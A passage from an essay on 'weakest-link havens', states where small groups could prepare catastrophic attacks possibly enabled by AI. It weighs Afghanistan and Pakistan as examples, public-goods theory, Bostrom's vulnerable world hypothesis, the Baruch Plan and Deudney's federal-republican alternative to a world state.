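# Weakest-link havens: states from which small groups could use AI to cause catastrophe

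## How one state can undo the restraint of all the others

A weakest-link haven is a state where a small group can prepare a catastrophe that every other state is trying to prevent. The worry began with terrorism and now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). If advanced AI systems give a handful of people the means of mass killing, governments can each agree to stop such people at home. The agreement may still fail if even one of nearly two hundred governments cannot or will not keep its part.

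Afghanistan before September 2001 is the standard example. The Taliban, who governed most of the country, let the jihadist network al-Qaeda run training camps there, and al-Qaeda used the refuge to organise the hijackings that killed just under 3,000 people in the United States. Stewart Patrick, a scholar of weak states, notes in *Civil Wars & Transnational Threats* (2017) that Afghanistan was desperately poor and had already been at war for more than two decades. The refuge may have survived the war that followed. According to a December 2025 United Nations monitoring report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the Taliban, now back in power, still allow al-Qaeda to operate.

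### The basic terms

A *small actor* is an individual or non-state group with far fewer resources than a state. Such an actor can still do great damage, because attack often takes fewer resources than defence. The economist Todd Sandler points out in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (2003) that a society has to protect itself everywhere, while terrorists can concentrate on a single vulnerable point; the 1993 World Trade Center bomb cost about $400 and did $550 million in damage. A *catastrophic capability* is the means to cause mass death or the collapse of vital systems, which is far more harm than that bomb did. The concern here is that advanced AI could help small actors acquire such a capability.

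*Mutual restraint* is an arrangement in which states bind themselves and one another to keep dangerous capabilities from being used, including by people on their own territory. A government can promise restraint by its own army and laboratories with some confidence, but how well it can keep a promise about every resident depends on the effectiveness of its police, courts and inspectors, and on its willingness to use them.

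A *haven* is a territory where a small actor can prepare a catastrophic act without the government there stopping it. Arsenault and Bacon (2014), in *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens*, emphasize security from pressure. By their account, neither a flat where a sleeper cell waits for orders nor a district where militants live in constant fear of detection is a haven. Groups use havens mostly to train, recruit, raise money and communicate. They seldom attack there, because attacks bring the pressure they came to escape. A haven need not be lawless; Basque separatists long had one in France.

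### Governments that cannot, will not, or prefer to help

An *incapable* state cannot stop the small actor, a *permissive* state does not try, and a *complicit* state helps with money, weapons, training or protection. The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of state does not work for another. Giving equipment to a state's security services is counterproductive if they are arming the group, and threatening a government achieves little if it has no forces to send against the group.

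A government can fall short on capacity, will or both. Patrick (2006), in *Weak States and Global Threats*, listed Mozambique and East Timor as weak but willing, Burma and Zimbabwe as able but unwilling, and Haiti and Sudan as neither able nor willing. He was grading government as a whole, from security to schools. Arsenault and Bacon want a much narrower measure of what a particular government can do about a particular group in a particular place. An army that can clear a foreign band out of border hills may be useless against a popular domestic movement, which calls for prosecutors and judges. A state can therefore be incapable of acting against one group and permissive towards another in the same year.

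In *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (2005), the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman argues that permissive states get too little attention. Before September 2001, al-Qaeda recruited and raised money in Germany with little interference, received funds from Saudis whom their government left alone, and planned operations in Malaysia. Byman stresses that none of these governments actively sponsored al-Qaeda and that several were its bitter enemies. In a talk at the Wilson Center, he said a regime passively supports a group if it "knowingly allows" the group to raise funds, use the country as a sanctuary or operate without interference.

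It is hard to tell from outside whether a government is knowingly tolerating a dangerous group, because it can always plead ignorance or incapacity. Brookings' *The Changing Nature of State Sponsorship of Terrorism* compares two cases that look alike from a distance. In Yemen the inaction was wilful, while in Jordan terrorist cells persisted despite a fierce campaign against them. The motive for inaction is often ordinary. If a group threatens only foreigners, moving against it may turn it into a domestic threat, and a weak government has little reason to take that risk.

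A government that chooses to permit a haven can also later become unable to close it. Pakistan was complicit in one, since its army trained and funded Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks, as a weapon against India. By 2014 the group had a 200-acre headquarters outside Lahore, ran schools, ambulances and blood banks, and recruited from the same population as the army. Arsenault and Bacon judged that Pakistan by then lacked the capacity to remove the group even if the generals changed their minds. Permitting a haven takes almost no effort, but closing one can take a great deal, and more the longer a government waits. For such cases, Arsenault and Bacon recommend helping courts and police in exchange for concrete signs that the government is willing to act, such as prosecutions or new laws.

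A state may also join the common arrangement and later stop complying or leave. Such a *defecting member* can be permissive or complicit, and may well be a capable state.

### Sum, best shot and weakest link

How much damage one haven does to everybody else depends on how the efforts of states combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out three possibilities in 1983. Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good, a benefit that all members of a group share, simply add up. Disaster relief funds work like that, and a donor who fails to pay costs the fund one donation. Under the *best-shot* rule the largest contribution alone sets the level: if one laboratory finds a vaccine and shares it, the idleness of the others does no harm. Under the *weakest-link* rule the smallest contribution sets it:

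G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

where gᵢ is what member i contributes and G is the amount of the good that everyone gets.

Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's example of Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dike along his own piece of coast. The whole island floods once the sea tops the lowest stretch, so anything a neighbour builds above that height is wasted. Even an islander who is terrified of the sea will therefore build no higher than the least worried islander does.

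Free riding, the usual problem with public goods, is absent here. In a textbook game that Brooks reproduces, each of two players can give up 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 only if both contribute. If both do, each gains 1 overall. If only one does, that player loses 1 and the other gets nothing, so neither benefits from leaving the contribution to the other. When each player makes a definite choice, the two stable outcomes are that both contribute or neither does. Which one occurs depends on trust, because contributing is the better choice if the other player is more likely than not to contribute.

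Trust becomes much harder to establish as the number of states grows. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but 190 states all have to contribute and each judges the others' reliability independently. Contributing is now worthwhile only if the probability that all 189 others will contribute is above one half, which requires each of them to be about 99.6% reliable. On these assumptions, one doubtful member is enough to remove everyone else's reason to contribute. The problem is less severe for actual states, since policing their own territory brings some benefit whatever happens abroad. Still, the calculation suggests that a known haven could do harm beyond the plots hatched there, by giving other states less reason to contribute.

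Brooks thinks economists have relied too heavily on the island example. A nervous islander can build a dike around his entire plot, including the inland side, so that his neighbour's laziness no longer matters to him. The weakest section of the coastal dike then no longer determines everyone's protection. This costs more because, on a square island split between two owners, the nervous one builds a dike as long as three sides of the island instead of two, and together they build five sides' worth where a shared dike needs four. Applied to havens, the objection is that a state might protect itself at home against attacks prepared abroad. How far it can do so depends on the weapon, and differs greatly between a contagious disease and a truck bomb.

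There is also a lot of room between the pure cases. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution counts most but the others still count for something, are common in cross-border problems, atmospheric monitoring among them. One formula can represent the whole range, a constant-elasticity form of the kind that Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, analysed:

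G = (g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ + … + gₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

G is the ordinary sum when ρ = 1. It approaches the smallest contribution as ρ falls towards minus infinity, and the largest as ρ rises towards infinity. Havens can therefore be a weakest-link problem to a greater or lesser degree.

### From dikes to failed states

Sandler's work brought this way of thinking to terrorism, and *Failed versus rogue states* (2015), an essay on Oxford University Press' blog under Clint Peinhardt's name, applies it to states that shelter terrorists. Rotberg's *Disorder in the Ranks* (2009) defines a failed state as one that delivers very little to its citizens and has lost its monopoly on violence. The essay treats such states as a weakest-link problem, because a single one that gives a transnational group refuge or training grounds keeps the threat alive for all other countries. Rogue states, which reject widely held norms,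 tend to pose a best-shot problem, because one great power or a small coalition can deal with them. The essay concludes that failed states are on average the harder problem, because every state that falls short needs shoring up, and the cost may become prohibitive in a world with many poor countries.

The same picture had become common in diplomacy. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said in 2004 that "our defenses are only as strong as their weakest link". Patrick quotes this line before complaining that claims of this kind had little evidence behind them.

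Some havens have features of both failed and rogue states. Afghanistan under the Taliban was poor and badly governed, and its rulers also supported the militants they hosted. A complicit haven like this creates a weakest-link problem because it lowers the minimum level of restraint, on which everyone's safety depends. Closing it can still be a best-shot problem, since one strong state may be able to do it alone.

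### A worked example

Suppose that in 189 of 190 states the authorities stop 99% of attempts to prepare a catastrophic act, and in the remaining one they stop 20%. Small actors make 100 attempts in all.

If the attempts are spread evenly across the states, about 0.53 of them occur in each state. About 0.99 attempts succeed in the 189 strong states combined and about 0.42 in the weak state, for a total of roughly 1.4. If every small actor moves to the weak state first, 80 attempts succeed.

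Suppose governments can spend money either to raise the 189 strong states from 99% to 99.9% or to raise the weak one from 20% to 90%.

| | Attempts fall evenly | All attempts move to the weakest state |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 1.4 succeed | 80 succeed |
| 189 states raised to 99.9% | 0.5 succeed | 80 succeed |
| Weak state raised to 90% | 1.0 succeed | 10 succeed |

Improving the strong states prevents more catastrophes when nobody moves, because nearly all the attempts happen there, but it prevents none when everybody moves. In that case, improving the weak state prevents 70. The columns differ because mobility changes how the states' contributions combine. The world's protection is the average of the 190 national stopping rates when actors are immobile, but the minimum of those rates when they are fully mobile.

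The simple example makes repairing one country look more effective than it is. If a second state also stops only 20% of attempts, raising the first to 90% achieves nothing, since everybody goes to the second. Patrick reported in 2006 that official counts of weak or fragile states ran from 30 to about 60, though not all of them attract terrorists. Even limited movement between states also does a lot of damage. If only one small actor in ten moves, about 9.3 attempts succeed, more than six times the 1.4 that succeed when nobody moves. Even 1.4 catastrophes would be a bad outcome, because a single weapon whose effects spread across borders may be enough to cause disaster in many countries.

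### When the weakest link really governs

The example depends heavily on movement. Sandler gives a reason to expect it: terrorists probe airport security until they find the weak airports, then attack there. The American figures he collected for 2000 list 426 transnational terrorist events, of which 200 struck US interests and none took place on US soil. We would expect this pattern if good defences at home pushed attacks elsewhere, but it does not prove that they did.

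He also shows how governments can make the displacement worse. In his model, two countries face the same network. A country that tightens its defence gains 6, but each country then loses 4, partly because the attack may hit the other one. Each does better by tightening, whatever the other does, but if both tighten, each ends up at −2 instead of the 0 it would have had if neither had. States that already stop 99% could spend heavily on a race like this while the haven stays open.

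But Sandler's airports are targets, whereas a haven is a base for preparing attacks. Switching bases can be harder than switching targets, which may require only a different plane ticket, because a group may have to move people, money and equipment into a country where its members stand out and have no friends. Evidence that terrorists switch targets is therefore fairly weak evidence that they can switch bases.

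A haven also has to supply what the work requires. Let q be the share of its chances that a group keeps after moving. At q = 1 the haven is as good a place to work as home, and at q = 0.05, 95% of otherwise workable plans fail there because something they need is missing. If all 100 attempts move, 80 × q succeed, so a q of 0.05 reduces the number of successes from 80 to 4. An attempt in a strong state gets past the authorities one time in a hundred, so a group that cares only about success still gains by leaving whenever 0.8 × q exceeds 0.01, which means whenever q is above 1/80. Small groups might therefore move to a very poorly supplied haven even though most of them would fail there.

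For terrorists, q depends on things like banking, transport and local protection. For AI, it might depend on *compute*, the chips and data centres used to train and run models. It might depend on much less if someone has published a sufficiently dangerous *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and, with enough compute, run. So the problem is a weakest-link one only to the extent that small actors can move and the haven gives them what they need. Where either condition fails, the sum is the better guide, and effort in well-run states is worth more than the dike image suggests.

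### Kinds of order, and four answers

Who should repair the weakest link, and by what right, is partly a question about political order. The political theorist Daniel Deudney distinguishes three kinds. In *anarchy*, no authority stands over the parties and no shared institution binds them, which is roughly how states live with one another even when each is orderly internally. In *hierarchy*, one party commands the rest. *Negarchy* is Deudney's own word for an order in which members restrain one another through institutions that nobody commands, and a review from the Carnegie Council treats it as the new element in his scheme. *The Philadelphian system* (2009) offers the American Union between 1787 and 1861 as a historical example. In *Bounding Power*, Deudney argues that security requires avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy.

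*Non-domination* is the republican idea that people are free when they are not subject to anyone's unchecked power, whether or not anyone uses it. On this view, hierarchy is objectionable even when the ruler behaves well, and a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Similarly, a state that a stronger neighbour may enter whenever it sees fit is dominated even while the neighbour stays out.

There are four competing answers to the haven problem. The first is a central authority with the power to inspect and stop small actors everywhere. The second is a federal-republican order, a union of self-governing polities whose common powers are limited, divided and checked. Its states would enforce the rule on one another without any of them being in command. The third is to leave enforcement to the states that are able to do it. This risks *hegemonic intervention*, in which a stronger state coerces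 a weaker one, decides for itself when to act and does not accept the same rule for itself. The fourth is capacity-building, which would give a state the money, training, equipment and staff to meet its obligations. This suits a government that is incapable, but does much less about one that is permissive or complicit.

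## The case for a central authority

A government that shelters a dangerous group can usually expect that no higher authority will overrule it. Other states can protest, pay, threaten or invade, but none has a standing right to send in inspectors and police. The most direct answer to the haven problem is to create a body with that right and enough force to exercise it against any state.

### Easy nukes

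In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way of putting one back. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's main illustration imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. In reality, physicists found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would want to keep the easy method secret, but he could persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why. If the US government banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would speculate about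 the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method independently. Confiscating glass and batteries would probably become politically possible only after a few cities had been destroyed, and some people would hide theirs. Bostrom imagines states resorting to paid informers, frequent raids and on-the-spot executions, and he calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build any more of them.

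The argument also applies to weapons that are harder to make than this, if a single use does enough damage. Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction if a semi-skilled team of five had to work for a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same work could produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects someone would probably destroy civilization within a few years. The more damage each successful attack does, the fewer the world can withstand, and the closer to perfect every government's policing has to be.

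### The hypothesis and the two remedies

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% for over a decade.

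The default condition has three parts:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and governments are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

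Bostrom uses "anarchy" here to mean both the lack of a common restraint on states and the disorder inside them. Even well-run countries have some of this disorder, since they fail to prevent every murder.

Bostrom sees little promise in stopping technology altogether, which would mean permanent stagnation, or in changing people's motives. One reason he doubts the second approach is that even halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk only slightly. Nobody knows how many such people a new weapon would need before it devastated civilization. Suppose that number is about equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of three to six orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing people lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), which would lower the risk by 5 to 10 percentage points. This is in line with Bostrom's rough guess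 of a 5 or 10% reduction.

That leaves better policing within states and stronger governance above them. For policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers review the recording and can send police or a drone. He estimates that monitoring the entire world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

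Global governance has to come in as well, because a state that could control its residents perfectly might decline to do so.

### The delinquent member

Bostrom briefly discusses states that fail to police their own territory. He imagines a biological weapon so powerful that one malicious use could cause a pandemic that kills billions. He writes that it would then be unacceptable for even one state to fail to set up the machinery for continuous surveillance and control of its citizens, or whatever else would prevent misuse "with virtually perfect reliability". He calls a state that refused, perhaps because it valued personal freedom too highly or had a constitutional right to privacy, "a delinquent member of the international community". Even if its institutions otherwise worked admirably, he compares it to a failed state whose lack of internal control makes it "a safe haven for pirates and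 international terrorists", although it would impose a far larger risk on everyone else. Other states, he writes, would certainly have "ground for complaint".

Unlike Afghanistan, this haven could be a well-run liberal democracy that is able to watch its residents but won't. The passage also complains about the problem without proposing a solution. Bostrom does say that effective global governance would help where states are reluctant, and in a parallel case about climate change he says that a global institution could compel every state to do its part. He doesn't explain how, or what the institution should do about a government that is willing but too weak.

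Bostrom does not insist on a world state. A single superpower would satisfy his hypothesis if it were dominant enough to impose a scheme on everybody in an emergency. He is more insistent about timing, because negotiations can take decades, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. By the time one reluctant nation joins, another may have changed its mind. Bad actors can already exploit lax countries in a small way. Bostrom notes that the rules on who may handle dangerous pathogens are not coordinated globally, so they could "shop around".

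He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also declines to judge whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh their dangers.

### A monopoly of the decisive weapons

A body that has to compel states must be stronger than they are. This argument is called Weberian because the sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate force. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Campbell Craig adopts the political scientist Alexander Wendt's four marks of a world state: a monopoly of force, legitimacy among its subjects, sovereignty, and the ability to act as a single agent. Craig focuses on the monopoly of force. A world government could not make members that kept nuclear weapons obey a law they rejected, and he expects that this would eventually lead to war, the government's collapse,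 or both. In an earlier essay, *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), he writes that the authority would also have to stop "subnational groups" from acquiring nuclear arsenals.

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, thinks a global monopoly on legitimate force will come about in any case. In his theory, anarchy makes war more and more destructive, and the struggle of individuals and groups for recognition eventually pushes states to form a common one. He guesses this will take 100 to 200 years, so it would be little help against a weapon that arrives sooner.

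Hans Morgenthau, the dominant realist thinker of the early Cold War, came to the Weberian view late. In 1947 he described a world state as a potential "totalitarian monster". By 1960, according to Craig, thermonuclear bombs and missiles had convinced him that only a world state could reliably end the danger of nuclear war. He thought that states would not disarm while others might be hiding weapons, and that only a world government could verify that nobody was. Yet he never campaigned for one, because the United States and the Soviet Union would first have had to settle their contest for power, and he did not believe they could do so by negotiation.

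The Weberian argument fits governments better than small actors. An authority that holds all the world's warheads can force any government to admit inspectors, but it still doesn't know what a few people are doing in a rented house. A monopoly is also feasible only if the weapon depends on something scarce. An authority can take custody of plutonium, but not of every window, as Bostrom's thought experiment would require. A dangerous open-weight AI model would be similarly hard to confiscate once thousands of people had downloaded it. The monopoly therefore deals with defecting states, but stopping small groups would still require something like Bostrom's policing, either by the authority itself or by national governments under compulsion.

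### The Baruch Plan

Governments came closest to designing such an authority in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Early that year the State Department's Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed gradually transferring American atomic materials, facilities and know-how to a United Nations commission. President Truman then asked Bernard Baruch, a financier and Democratic Party veteran, to prepare the plan that the United States would submit.

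Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces Baruch's speech of 14 June, which proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would control uranium and thorium supplies, own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect all the others. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would always be able to recognize misuse. These powers were meant to make inspection simpler. Any dangerous plant that inspectors saw outside the Authority's control would be a violation whatever its owner claimed, so they would not have to work out what each national plant was really for.

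Baruch wanted states to agree in advance on penalties for illegally possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without a licence. Under his plan, no great power could use its UN veto to protect a violator. He thought delay too dangerous, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might be able to produce a bomb within 12 months. He also suggested punishing individuals on the principles of the Nuremberg trials, and wanted the Authority's surveys to ensure that neither nations nor their citizens were secretly working with raw materials. On paper, a government could not keep inspectors out or shield a guilty resident.

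In Craig's account, American leaders had already turned against real international control. News of Soviet atomic spying had broken in February, and they would not risk giving up the bomb only to find that the Soviet Union had secretly built one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered even a 99% guarantee against cheating insufficient. So Baruch's version of the plan let the United States keep its bombs and withhold its materials and information until full inspection was in place. Craig thinks Truman mainly wanted to avoid the blame when the plan failed.

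Under the same terms, Stalin would have had to admit inspectors who were mostly Western, abandon a bomb project that Washington already knew about, and surrender the veto that protected him from punishment, all while the United States remained armed. Only the Americans could have staffed the Authority and supplied the troops to invade a violator, so Moscow saw international control as American control. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that UN delegates also had private doubts about the veto clause, which some called "unrealistic".

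The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the talks then deadlocked because the Americans wanted control before they gave up any bombs, while the Soviets wanted a ban before they would negotiate seriously. Neither side changed its position in six months, and the Soviet Union abstained when Baruch's proposal came to a vote on 31 December. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin followed the matter closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

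If neither side wanted the plan to succeed, its failure is a poor test of whether the Authority would have worked. It does show a problem that any successor would have to solve. Great powers won't disarm until the authority is reliable, which it can't be against them until they disarm. Craig proposes a compromise among all the nuclear powers, including illiberal ones, and dismisses Deudney's alternative as American rule. The great powers might agree more readily on a body with authority over weak states alone, but that would amount to hegemonic intervention carried out jointly.

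### Doubts about the trend

The argument so far assumes that small groups are becoming, or will become, much more dangerous. The economist Robin Hanson questioned this in a November 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing small groups doing more and more damage, whether with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also cited Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on an index of theoretical lethality and found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon score about the same per dollar. The heavier weapons also need large support teams. Hanson worried, too, that extreme, unlikely scenarios are a bad basis for policy, since one can equally imagine extreme scenarios in which more governance causes the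 disaster.

Hanson's point is a good reply to people who say the trend is already visible. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis itself, which concerns a threshold that the world may not have reached. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from a chart of weapons drawn in 1930. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, adds that it is little comfort that nobody has found an easy way to cause catastrophe by accident, because dangerous weapons usually come from people who understand a subject and search it deliberately. Hanson was also writing before the AI systems behind the present concern existed. Still, a threshold that can't be detected until somebody crosses it is very hard to disprove, which makes it an uncomfortable basis for a permanent authority over everyone.

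### A tyranny with no outside

Immanuel Kant stopped short of recommending a world state because he feared it could become tyrannical. A national tyranny has neighbours, who may defeat it, help its rebels or take in its refugees. Under a world government, rebels would have no foreign support and no other country to flee to.

*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* offers two replies. First, Kant lived when war could not kill everybody, so the alternative to a world state is worse now than it was then. Second, a world government would have no foreign enemies, which rulers have often used to justify conscription, martial law and the suppression of dissent. The second reply is Deudney's, though he rejects a hierarchical world state.

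This reply is weak when applied to havens. An authority created to catch small groups would have permanent enemies inside its territory and could never be sure who they were. That would give it a justification for a great deal of repression, even without foreign enemies.

Bostrom accepts that global governance could create a single point of failure. If a world government came under the control of a pernicious ideology, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He suggests requiring the consent of several independent parties before a surveillance system can operate, but leaves open how likely this is in practice. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times could forestall a worse one built in a panic. He may be right, but anyone who later took over the careful system would also control its surveillance.

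### Havens inside a world state

Even a benign central authority that held all the decisive weapons would still govern some places badly. As *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* concedes, even the most effective national governments have not eradicated crime. A haven needs a government that is weak or unwilling to act, and that can exist without an international border. Pakistan, for example, had a large army and full legal authority over the site of Lashkar-e-Tayyiba's headquarters near Lahore.

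In the earlier example, 80 attempts in 100 would still succeed under a world state if every small actor could move to the worst-policed province. Moving might even get easier if the world state relaxed its internal borders.

The authority would, however, have the advantage of no longer needing a local government's consent. It could dismiss a governor who helped a group or ignored it, and tax rich provinces to pay for police in poor ones. It would therefore help most where local governments are permissive or complicit. Where a local government is willing but incapable, the authority would have to recruit, train and supervise people who know the area, much as an outside donor would, and this would be slow even with legal supremacy.

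## The federal-republican case: states that bind one another

Deudney agrees with advocates of a world state that heavily armed states can't safely go on living in anarchy, but he disagrees about what should replace it. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he distinguishes a world government from a world state and argues that states could create the first without the second by binding one another.

### Two ways to be unsafe

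Deudney traces insecurity to "the absence of restraint on violent power" in passages that a reader copied into a blog post, *Deudney* (2008). In them, he considers the extremes of anarchy and hierarchy "fundamentally alike" because nobody can restrain the neighbours under anarchy or the ruler under hierarchy. John Locke thought hierarchy could be worse. In a passage that *The Philadelphian system* quotes, he writes that being exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 is more dangerous than being exposed to that of 100,000 separate men.

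The danger of anarchy depends on *violence interdependence*, roughly how much harm people in one place can do to people in another. Two valleys separated by a mountain range can manage without a common authority as long as neither can get an army across, but not once both have long-range missiles. Deudney calls anarchy with intense violence interdependence a "first anarchy", and he thinks nobody can be secure in one. As weapons have improved, the area that needs common restraint has grown, and it now covers the whole planet because ballistic missiles can reach anywhere on Earth within an hour.

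Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, argues that the usual routes to a world state are closed. In the past, states formed when one group conquered the others around it, or when people joined together against an outside threat. Nuclear weapons have made rivals easier to destroy and harder to conquer, and unless humans settle space, a worldwide union would have no outsiders to fear.

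The lack of an outside enemy removes a motive for uniting, but it also supports Deudney's reply to the fear of a world tyranny, because a union that includes every possible invader does not need a standing army to repel them. Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument in *Federalist* 8, a 1787 newspaper essay defending the proposed American Constitution. He argued that if the American states split into rival confederacies, each would need a standing army and a stronger executive to command it. Nations in constant danger, he wrote, eventually become willing "to run the risk of being less free".

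### The American union before the Civil War

In *The Philadelphian system*, Deudney argues that his historical model, the American union of 1787 to 1861, was neither a state nor a system of states. The federal government had no monopoly on legitimate violence, and the members had too little autonomy to count as independent countries. Touring the country in the 1830s, Alexis de Tocqueville saw two almost independent governments and "twenty-four small sovereign nations".

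European theorists of the absolute state, such as Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, argued that sovereignty belonged to the state apparatus or its head. The Americans placed it in the people, who delegated some powers to the union and others to the states, so neither level could claim full sovereignty. Madison wrote that each state's equal vote in the Senate both recognized the sovereignty the state had kept and helped preserve it.

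The union also divided military power, because the states had militias of armed citizens. Madison estimated in *Federalist* 46 that the country could support a standing army of 25,000 or 30,000 men at most. If the federal government tried to rule by force, nearly half a million militiamen would oppose that army, led by officers from their own ranks.

The founders were willing to divide power only up to a point. The Constitutional Convention considered copying ancient Rome, which had two consuls at a time, but decided that forces in the field needed a single commander. A union that had to stop a catastrophe at a few days' notice would face the same pressure to put one person in charge.

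The founders also worried about governments that were too weak. Shortly before the convention, debtors in western Massachusetts rebelled under Daniel Shays, and the state's militia refused to suppress them. Massachusetts was briefly what this report calls an incapable state. Alarm about the rebellion increased support for a stronger union.

Deudney acknowledges that the system depended partly on its time and place, and that the Civil War ended it. He also notes its many aggressions against Native American peoples, so the members' restraint towards one another did not extend to outsiders. Morgenthau objected more fundamentally that the founding was an event in the history of a single nation, exceptional in size but not in form. If he was right, a shared identity may explain much of what Deudney credits to the institutions, and a union of nearly two hundred nations would lack that identity.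 Marquis and Coyne, in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, also reject the idea that the system could work internationally.

### From rival states to small groups

The theory so far concerns governments, but it also applies to small actors because of what Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, calls leakage, the passing of nuclear capabilities from states to other groups. He lists cults, revolutionary movements, coup plotters, criminal gangs, accelerationists (extremists who want to hasten society's collapse) and anarchists as groups with plausible motives for using them. Leakage is one of his six reasons for thinking the case for nuclear disarmament is stronger now than early in the Cold War.

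The test of violence interdependence also applies to these groups, because it depends on a weapon's reach, not on who owns it. A cult that can poison only its own village is a matter for the local police. If the cult obtains a nuclear bomb or a contagious pathogen, the safety of people on other continents also depends on how well those police do their job.

So the restraints that states place on one another also have to apply within each state. A government could dismantle all its warheads and still lose track of the plutonium. In *Bounding Power*, Deudney describes a republican order as having "balances all the way up and down", and the risk of such leaks gives governments a reason to extend the restraints down to individuals.

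This brings back the danger of hierarchy, this time from the police. Deudney accepts that leakage calls for international cooperation in counter-terrorism, policing and intelligence. But he warns that counter-terrorism produces "liberty fallout", the erosion of individual rights, and cites a 1975 law review article by Russell Ayres on what policing plutonium would do to civil liberties.

He thinks that building and maintaining nuclear arsenals has already damaged free government by making states more despotic, more secretive and less accountable to voters. He cites, among other works, his own chapter "Omniviolence, Arms Control, and Limited Government", published in 2010 in a volume edited by Tulis and Macedo. If nuclear weapons concentrate power in a few people, and the search for stray weapons gives those people a larger role, a government could protect its people from small groups while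 becoming a greater danger to them itself.

### Controlling materials instead of watching people

Deudney's solution is to control dangerous capabilities as far as possible, so that governments have less need to watch everybody. Watching everybody would flag many harmless people. As a rough illustration, suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people would use a catastrophic weapon if they could, and that a surveillance system classifies 99.9% of people correctly. It would flag 999 of the 1,000, but also about 8 million harmless people, so the police would have to investigate about 8,000 harmless people for every dangerous person they found.

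Nuclear material, which every bomb needs, is far easier to watch. Instruments can detect its radiation, and Deudney estimates that the world's entire stock would roughly fill a high-school basketball gymnasium. He would begin with a complete inventory, then end plutonium production and reduce uranium enrichment. The inspections would burden the operators of a limited number of facilities, and almost nobody else would notice them. He compares such controls to zoning rules and building codes, which can keep dynamite out of houses without anyone having to find out which residents are angry.

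For governments, Deudney favours a *recessed deterrent*. States would dismantle their deployed weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them, at isolated and heavily defended sites that the other members could monitor. This would "lengthen the fuse", because a state that decided to use nuclear weapons would first have to rebuild them. If one member began to rebuild, the others could do the same, so deterrence would survive without a central arsenal. Deudney prefers this to giving one global body all the remaining nuclear capability, a step he expects the nuclear states would strenuously resist.

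The recessed deterrent does little to stop small groups. A threat to rebuild an arsenal won't deter a cult that has no territory and may want to die. Every preserved site is also one more place from which material could leak.

Another of Deudney's proposals could make leakage worse. He wants to restrain weapons development before a discovery becomes a weapon, and he revives the physicist Niels Bohr's idea of laboratories open to the world. In one version, all states would publish the results of their weapons tests. This would reassure rival governments, but it could also teach a small group what works. In the version Deudney prefers, states would conduct tests only in cooperation with all the others. That would be safer if the participants kept the results to themselves, but nearly two hundred governments might not keep a secret for long. Publishing an AI model's weights creates a similar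 conflict, because it lets outsiders examine the model for dangers but also lets them use it.

Controls on capability, like a central monopoly of weapons, work best when a weapon depends on something scarce. If it depends mostly on knowledge or on files that anyone can copy, governments are pushed back towards watching people, which again threatens liberty.

### A union with almost no force of its own

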